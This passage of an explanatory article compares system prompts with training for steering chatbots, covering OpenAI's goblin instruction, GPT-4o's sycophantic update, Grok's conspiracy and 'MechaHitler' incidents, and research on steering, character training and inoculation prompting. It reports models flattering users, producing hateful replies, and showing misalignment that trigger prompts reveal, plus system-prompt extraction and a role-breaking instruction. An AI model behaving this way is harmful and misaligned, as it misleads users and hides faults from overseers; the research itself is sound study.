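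OpenAI addressed the problem with another prompt, adding an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Under this instruction, the model must not talk about the listed creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appears twice in the same document, according to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

This instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for people who want the creatures back, which would be pointless if the model had lost the habit. Gizmodo also describes a Google employee who ran agents on GPT-5.5 in a different program, where at least one agent wrote "goblin" several times in a day. This is only one person's chat log, but it fits what we would expect from the same weights without the instruction. OpenAI gave no figures for how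 well the instruction worked.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had used a system prompt as a temporary fix for a more serious fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

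OpenAI attributes the fault to training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The model became sycophantic even though OpenAI's own *Model Spec* has a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

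Before the launch, OpenAI ran a comparison test in which it gave the update to a small number of users and measured their reactions. These users seemed to like it, but people can like flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was faster, but the company didn't consider it sufficient. OpenAI published no measurement of the sycophantic model under the new prompt, so it is unclear how much sycophancy remained before the rollback.

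Outsiders at first blamed GPT-4o's old system prompt. An OpenAI employee had posted that the model launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the wording from before and after the fix. The software developer Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", which looked like an obvious cause, and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. Even people who know the product well can't reliably tell what a prompt does by reading it.

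OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect outputs less than further training does. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures compare two models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training against sycophancy. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as the reward in that training, and a model may do better on such a score than readers would judge.

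*FIGS* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations with and without an instruction to prioritize accuracy. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy. The instruction lowered every model's failure rate in these scenarios, but it also made every model worse in another 110, which test whether a model supports people when they deserve it. About half of these new failures were severe. A company that measured only flattery would miss this side effect. Testing only first replies would also have missed most of the sycophancy, because 94% of the sycophantic failures came later in the conversation.

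### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, changes to its prompt caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to start bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions a picture of a dog and a request about a baseball player. When users objected that the reply was off topic, Grok apologized and immediately returned to the conspiracy theory. Users couldn't see the instruction behind these replies, and nothing they typed could reliably undo it.

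xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduces, blames an unauthorized change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier prompt, and a week later Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources.

Removing an instruction doesn't always restore the old answers. In February, xAI changed Grok's prompt to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, then withdrew the change. In April, Grok's answers to the same questions were still softer than before, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control. Changes in the posts and search results Grok can draw on might also explain the difference.

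The July incident comes closer to an experiment. Late on July 7, an update brought outdated instructions back into use, and for 16 hours they affected how Grok responded to posts. It made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones matter. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified as the cause:

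- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two look like harmless advice on tone. Instructions about tone changed the substance of the replies, apparently because they led Grok to imitate the other posts in a thread, which fits the persona account.

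xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. This is true of what changed that night, but it doesn't clear the model. How far a model will follow a hateful thread when someone tells it to match the tone depends on its training. xAI could have tested this by giving the same lines to other models. It published no counts from its ablations either, so the effect of each line is unknown.

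A week later, the incident affected Grok's answers again through its search tool. The newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. In response, xAI added lines to the prompt, quoted in Willison (2025), telling Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This time xAI used the prompt to fix the problem, and as with the goblins, the prompt restrained a tendency it had not caused.

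### Personalities and saved instructions

Users also have prompt-based controls that they don't need to write. Fidji Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that OpenAI offers personalities in ChatGPT because its research found that many people prefer a few simple choices to a long list of settings or a blank box. By September 2026 there were six personalities besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025 the company added separate menus for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each with the options more, less and default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025).

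OpenAI says in its help pages that the personality a user selects doesn't affect everything ChatGPT writes. Someone who selects Friendly and asks for code, for example, should get ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can also override the personality. If a user picks Quirky and gets serious replies, the cause may be a preference for seriousness that she mentioned months ago.

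OpenAI also states that personalities change only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Its help pages give no test results to support this. The claim may well be true of the current presets, but the Grok incident is a reason to want test results, because two of the three lines that xAI blamed were also about how to communicate.

Whether a saved instruction works can depend on the company that makes the product. ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, even when a user's custom instructions told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would now comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. The company released GPT-5.1 the same month, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes one version as better at following instructions. The users' instruction began to work,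 with no change in its wording, because OpenAI changed the product.

### Which companies publish their prompts

Most AI companies don't publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine companies, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed models. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025. The other seven companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) published none. But in April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

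The index is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its Codex instructions are public. That is how people found the line about goblins. Some of the other companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which commits them to including the system prompt in a report on each model. But the report is for regulators, and users can't read it.

Published prompts can save users wasted effort. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a rule that Anthropic added for Claude Fable 5.1. Once Claude has declined to reproduce a song lyric, it should keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. A user who has read the rule knows that rephrasing is not supposed to help. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", which had drawn complaints.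 This resembles the goblin instruction, although nobody has shown that these words are a habit from training. Users can also learn from the published Claude Opus 5 prompt that someone who selected a Fable model may be getting answers from Opus 5, because Anthropic redirects some queries for safety reasons.

Even the prompts that Anthropic publishes are incomplete. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, the output contained detailed rules for using it, along with a claim that they came from further instructions that the software includes when particular features are on. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence because it may be fabricated, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that the published versions leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

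Published prompts also have to be kept up to date. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, and by July it had made a history of them public. Willison searched that history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and didn't find it. xAI was updating the collection by hand, so someone who checked it on July 8 to see why Grok was praising Hitler would have read a different prompt from the one in use.

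## Direct comparisons of prompting with training

OpenAI has fixed some faults in its chatbots with prompts and others with training, but it has published no test of both methods on the same fault. Researchers have compared the two directly on small open models. Prompts were best at getting a requested topic into a reply, while training was best at keeping a character in place after someone told the model to drop it.

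### Getting a topic into a reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. Each test used 500 concepts, and the models were two open ones, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 72 answers that contained the concept. Steering methods changed the model's activations while it wrote.

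A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/answer + 1/fluency)

If someone asks for a soup recipe and the reply is full of bridges (2 points), contains half a recipe (1) and is fluent (2), the score is 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" does not help. The table shows each model's average score across two sets of concepts.

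| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (steers along one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference of average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

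Prompting led only on the larger model. On the smaller one, it tied with LoReFT and barely beat full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tried on only 20 concepts. The steering methods lost to prompting even though the researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and kept the best, while prompting had one attempt. Prompting's best score was still only about half of the maximum.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoders perform better than these results suggest. They used labeled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to find features that matched a topic more closely. Steering with those features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They also note that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers had already trained these models to follow instructions.

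A prompt draws on all the instruction training that Google gave Gemma, while the fine-tuning in this test added 72 examples. The results in the table therefore show that once a company has trained a model to follow instructions, a sentence in a prompt can do more than a small amount of further training. They are not evidence that prompts beat training in general.

### Where steering catches up

Prompting has its clearest advantage over steering when the request is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested goals at three levels of detail. Its scores run from 0 to 4 and again combine the goal with relevance and fluency. These are the scores for personality goals on Gemma 2 9B.

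| Goal | Prompt | Steering with a difference of averages | Steering with a trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait, such as autonomy | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| A way to express it, such as stressing one's own choices | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| A particular word, such as "self-authored" | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Steering matched or beat prompting on the broad goals but did very poorly when the goal was an exact word. This is probably because a steering vector captures what many example texts have in common, while a prompt can name the word directly.

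Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, narrowed the gap by training steering to imitate prompts. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction, ran the model over the same reply without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is the effect of the prompt at each token. It was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore lets the push vary:

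steered activations = a + α · λ(a) · z, where λ(a) = max(0, a · w + b)

Here a is the model's activations at one token, z is the direction of the trait, and α is the overall steering strength. The function λ uses the activations to estimate how strongly to steer that token. Heyman and Vandeputte fitted z, w and b so that the steered activations resembled the prompted ones.

On the *AxBench* task, the best version of steering scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the 2B model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. On the 2B model, however, the steered replies answered the request noticeably less well. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, steering alone usually did worse than prompting, but combining the two worked better than either alone. The table gives results for a version that steers at a single layer.

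| Model | Followed, steering alone | Followed, prompt alone | Followed, both | Coherence, prompt alone | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 63% | 73% | 90% | 85 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 67% | 83% | 89 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 86% | 82 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 86% | 93% | 95 | 95 |

Hwang and colleagues built VALIGN to reduce framing effects by combining a prompt with steering. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), prompting remains competitive with steering, and sometimes beats it, when text quality is taken into account.

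Steering also needs separate training for each instruction. In their plain-language summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte say the method handles single instructions, not whole system prompts. With a one-line prompt, a user can ask for answers that are short, formal and in Spanish.

### Keeping a character under pressure

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into three small open models, including a sarcastic persona, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one. They compared the results with those of system prompts and activation steering.

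The training starts from a prompt. For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to joke about one's own mistakes. They put it in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered a set of requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to change the small model's weights, making the in-character answers more probable relative to its own.

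In the next stage, the small model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, for instance as an encyclopedia entry about itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning the model on these texts added details of the character that the constitution had left out.

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each method kept the models in persona by giving them 500 requests with one of eight added instructions meant to break the role. One told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier then guessed the persona from the reply. System prompts were especially brittle, and models using them often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering kept Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in persona well but worked poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The full training was the most robust on average.

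The test is not fully even-handed, because "real identity" can mean different things for the two models. For a model that is sarcastic only because of its system prompt, it can reasonably mean the standard assistant, so dropping the sarcasm follows the instruction. After character training, sarcasm is the model's default, so staying sarcastic may follow the same instruction equally well. The results are therefore good evidence that training changed the default, but weaker evidence that the trained model would ignore a plain request to stop being sarcastic.

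When a prompt conflicts with a character the model was trained to have, either the developer or the user loses control. If the character persists, a developer who wanted it to be dependable benefits, but a user who wrote the prompt to remove it loses the only control she had.

A second test is closer to ordinary use. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score for the right persona was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma after the full training, and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage alone. The self-written data apparently helped the model keep its character even when the first reply was out of character. Maiya and colleagues report no result for system prompts on this test.

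They also had a language model choose the more coherent of two replies to the same request.

| Model | Preferred training over prompting | Preferred training over steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% | 82.1% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is consistent with no difference between training and prompting. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which also wrote the small models' training answers and may favor text that resembles its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circular results and call for human raters. The three small models each have fewer than 10 billion weights. Larger models follow system prompts more reliably, so the gap between training and prompting might be much smaller for them.

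### Training a prompt into the weights

The first stage of this pipeline is a relative of context distillation, a way to make a model behave as if it always had a certain prompt. The developer collects requests x and trains a new version of the model to make this quantity small:

average over x of KL[ P_old(answer | prompt, x) ‖ P_new(answer | x) ]

In plain context distillation, the teacher is a model with a prompt, and the student is the same model trained to match the teacher's output probabilities without the prompt. The student therefore has to produce the prompted behavior from its weights. KL divergence measures how far the student's probability distribution lies from the teacher's, and it is zero when they are identical. Maiya and colleagues used a larger teacher and trained on preferences instead of matching probabilities.

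Distilling a prompt into a model's weights frees the context space the prompt took up, and a long conversation can't push the instruction out of context. But distillation copies the behavior the prompt produced only on requests like those in the training set, including any unwanted side effects. It also removes the instruction's place in the order of priority. If a bank's system prompt limits replies to 100 words, a model can treat the limit as the operator's and weigh it against a user's request. After distillation, the model applies the same limit without an instruction that shows where it came from, and deleting the system prompt won't lift it.

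Companies use written principles in training on a much larger scale. Anthropic trains Claude with the constitution it published in January 2026, which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Because the constitution is used in training, it can influence Claude's answers even when the prompt doesn't contain it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full training method.

The wording of such a document still matters, because developers now use it to train the model. To test theirs, Maiya and colleagues asked models to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then inferred a ranking of about 150 traits from 25,000 replies. Their "loving" constitution made the three models much more alike, raising the average correlation between the models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The "flourishing" constitution, which asks for hard truths and the good of humanity, produced a similar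 character that was less prone to flattery.

### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the original prompts, the model learned to do both. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that line after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

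Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. Training adjusts weights more when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. For example, with invented numbers, if the model assigns Spanish a probability of 0.001, the loss is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9, and training changes the weights a lot. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and training does little to make the model use Spanish in general.

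They tested this idea with an invented association. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association could inoculate the model only after it had learned the association.

Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider harm from training on insecure code, but a prompt of similar form that mentioned no fault did not. The effect therefore depends on the prompt's meaning, not only on using different prompts in training and in use.

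But exact wording matters too. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on conversations in which it agreed with a user's correct math solution, which also taught it to agree with wrong ones. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced that sycophancy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. They advise choosing prompts that already bring out the fault strongly in the model before training. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how much it later helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The advice failed for a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, because none of the prompts brought out the fault.

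Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" line and then tried other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. These were especially common with a prompt made from two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code responded this way. The same words can therefore be harmless in one model and harmful in another because of their training, though the result isn't evidence of how xAI trained Grok.

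In another experiment, the training data presented facts about Hitler's life as the model's own, always in a distinctive answer format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies when a test question used that format. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in most training runs. When the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the figure rose to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character also made it identify itself as Hitler again in many runs. Training on the model's own answers reduced such effects in GPT-4.1 but didn't remove them.

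Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop users from triggering the hidden behavior. They replaced the English inoculation prompt with an invented token, trained the token to represent the unwanted behavior, and deleted it from the model's vocabulary before use. A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice with an English inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed that prompt, compared with 0.1% for the version trained with the invented token.

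The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and on one of the three models it also weakened a harmless trait the researchers wanted to keep. The fault remained in the weights, and in two of the three models an attacker with access to the weights could bring it back by searching for strange strings of text. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting in some high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

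### Training a model to ignore wording

Training can also make prompts more dependable. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on several wordings of each task to get the same result from every wording. He found that the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation on individual examples. A wording that helps with one question hurts with another, so searching for the single best prompt can't solve the problem.

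When a model is trained on several wordings at once, their effects partly cancel out. Each wording produces its own gradient, the list of changes it would make to the model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings would have made changes in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

One of Sadrieh's remedies, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it finds the direction with the most support and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes from three wordings are +3, +2 and −2, an ordinary average gives +1, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. Prompt-DARE is similar but discards changes at random and scales up the rest.

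When Sadrieh updated all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Halving a variance reduces the typical swing, measured by the standard deviation, by about 29%. Simply training on more wordings raised accuracy further but didn't reliably make the models more consistent.

This kind of training helps users because a model that reacts less to accidental wording is easier to control deliberately. The developer must also decide which wordings to treat as equivalent. If the training set treats "late with 2 of 24" and "on time with 22 of 24" as equivalent, the model may learn to ignore a frame that affected loan decisions. If it treats "be brief" and "be thorough" as equivalent, users lose a control they wanted. Sadrieh's experiments concern equivalent task instructions, so they don't show whether the benefit extends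 to frames.

### What a prompt can't do with fixed weights

The number of possible prompts limits what short prompts can do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, but there are 2¹⁶⁷, or about 1.9 × 10⁵⁰, ways to answer 167 yes-or-no questions. If the model always gives its most probable answer, each prompt produces only one pattern of answers, so ten-token prompts cannot produce every pattern. Training could in principle make a large enough network memorize any of them.

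*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results for prompts made of ordinary tokens. No fixed transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can solve every task, even with prompts whose length may grow polynomially with the length of the answer. The paper also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Prompts much shorter than the task usually add little, and much longer ones can make the model give the same answer to every query of the same length.

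These theorems concern worst cases and a single prompt that has to serve every question in a task. But a user can write a new prompt for each question, and rarely wants an arbitrary pattern of answers. Yu and colleagues also cite work by Petrov and others on specially designed transformers that can approximate a wide range of functions given the right prompt, so a limit for one set of weights needn't apply to another.

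The limits of prompting also apply to soft prompts, which consist of freely chosen numbers instead of words. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a one-layer transformer with fixed weights, soft prompts can fail on a dataset of two examples, a limitation that fine-tuning doesn't share.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a more intuitive example. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone now wants it to predict flips of a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Without a prompt, the network's best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). A prompt can only add flips to those counts. The table compares the correct predictions with the network's after a run of heads.

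| Heads in a row | Correct chance of another | No prompt | Prompt of two heads and two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The prompt corrects the prediction after ten heads but makes the prediction after a single head inaccurate. No number of extra flips can make the network predict as if only two coins exist. In the experiments, soft prompts improved predictions but couldn't overcome this limit, while changing the network's weights allowed more flexibility. This is expected under the inference account of framing, because a prompt can shift probability among the possibilities a network learned during training but can't replace the whole set.

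### What training costs

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's general abilities. Maiya and colleagues' table shows this for two personas, although they conclude that character training left general abilities almost unchanged except in the harmful persona. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the "flourishing" persona and to 47.4% with the "loving" one, about four standard errors in each case. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning rose by about 11 and 10 points, respectively. Unlike a prompt's side effects, these changes persist in every conversation.

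Using more training to correct a fault that training introduced is slow and hard to check. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, so the model would have passed a normal test. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. Training had made the model newly sensitive to format, and someone who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to test for this.

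Adding ordinary conversations after the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 conversations, the rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. A developer can test a new system prompt within minutes, but each of these corrections requires data, another training run and a search for triggers that may not resemble the fault.

The remaining drawback is that everyone who uses a set of weights gets the same training. A company can avoid this by keeping a separate small addition to the weights for each customer, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service let Tan and colleagues train their own versions of GPT-4.1. Ordinary chatbot users, however, share one model, so people who had never selected ChatGPT's Nerdy personality could ask it to mention goblins less often but couldn't undo the training behind those mentions.
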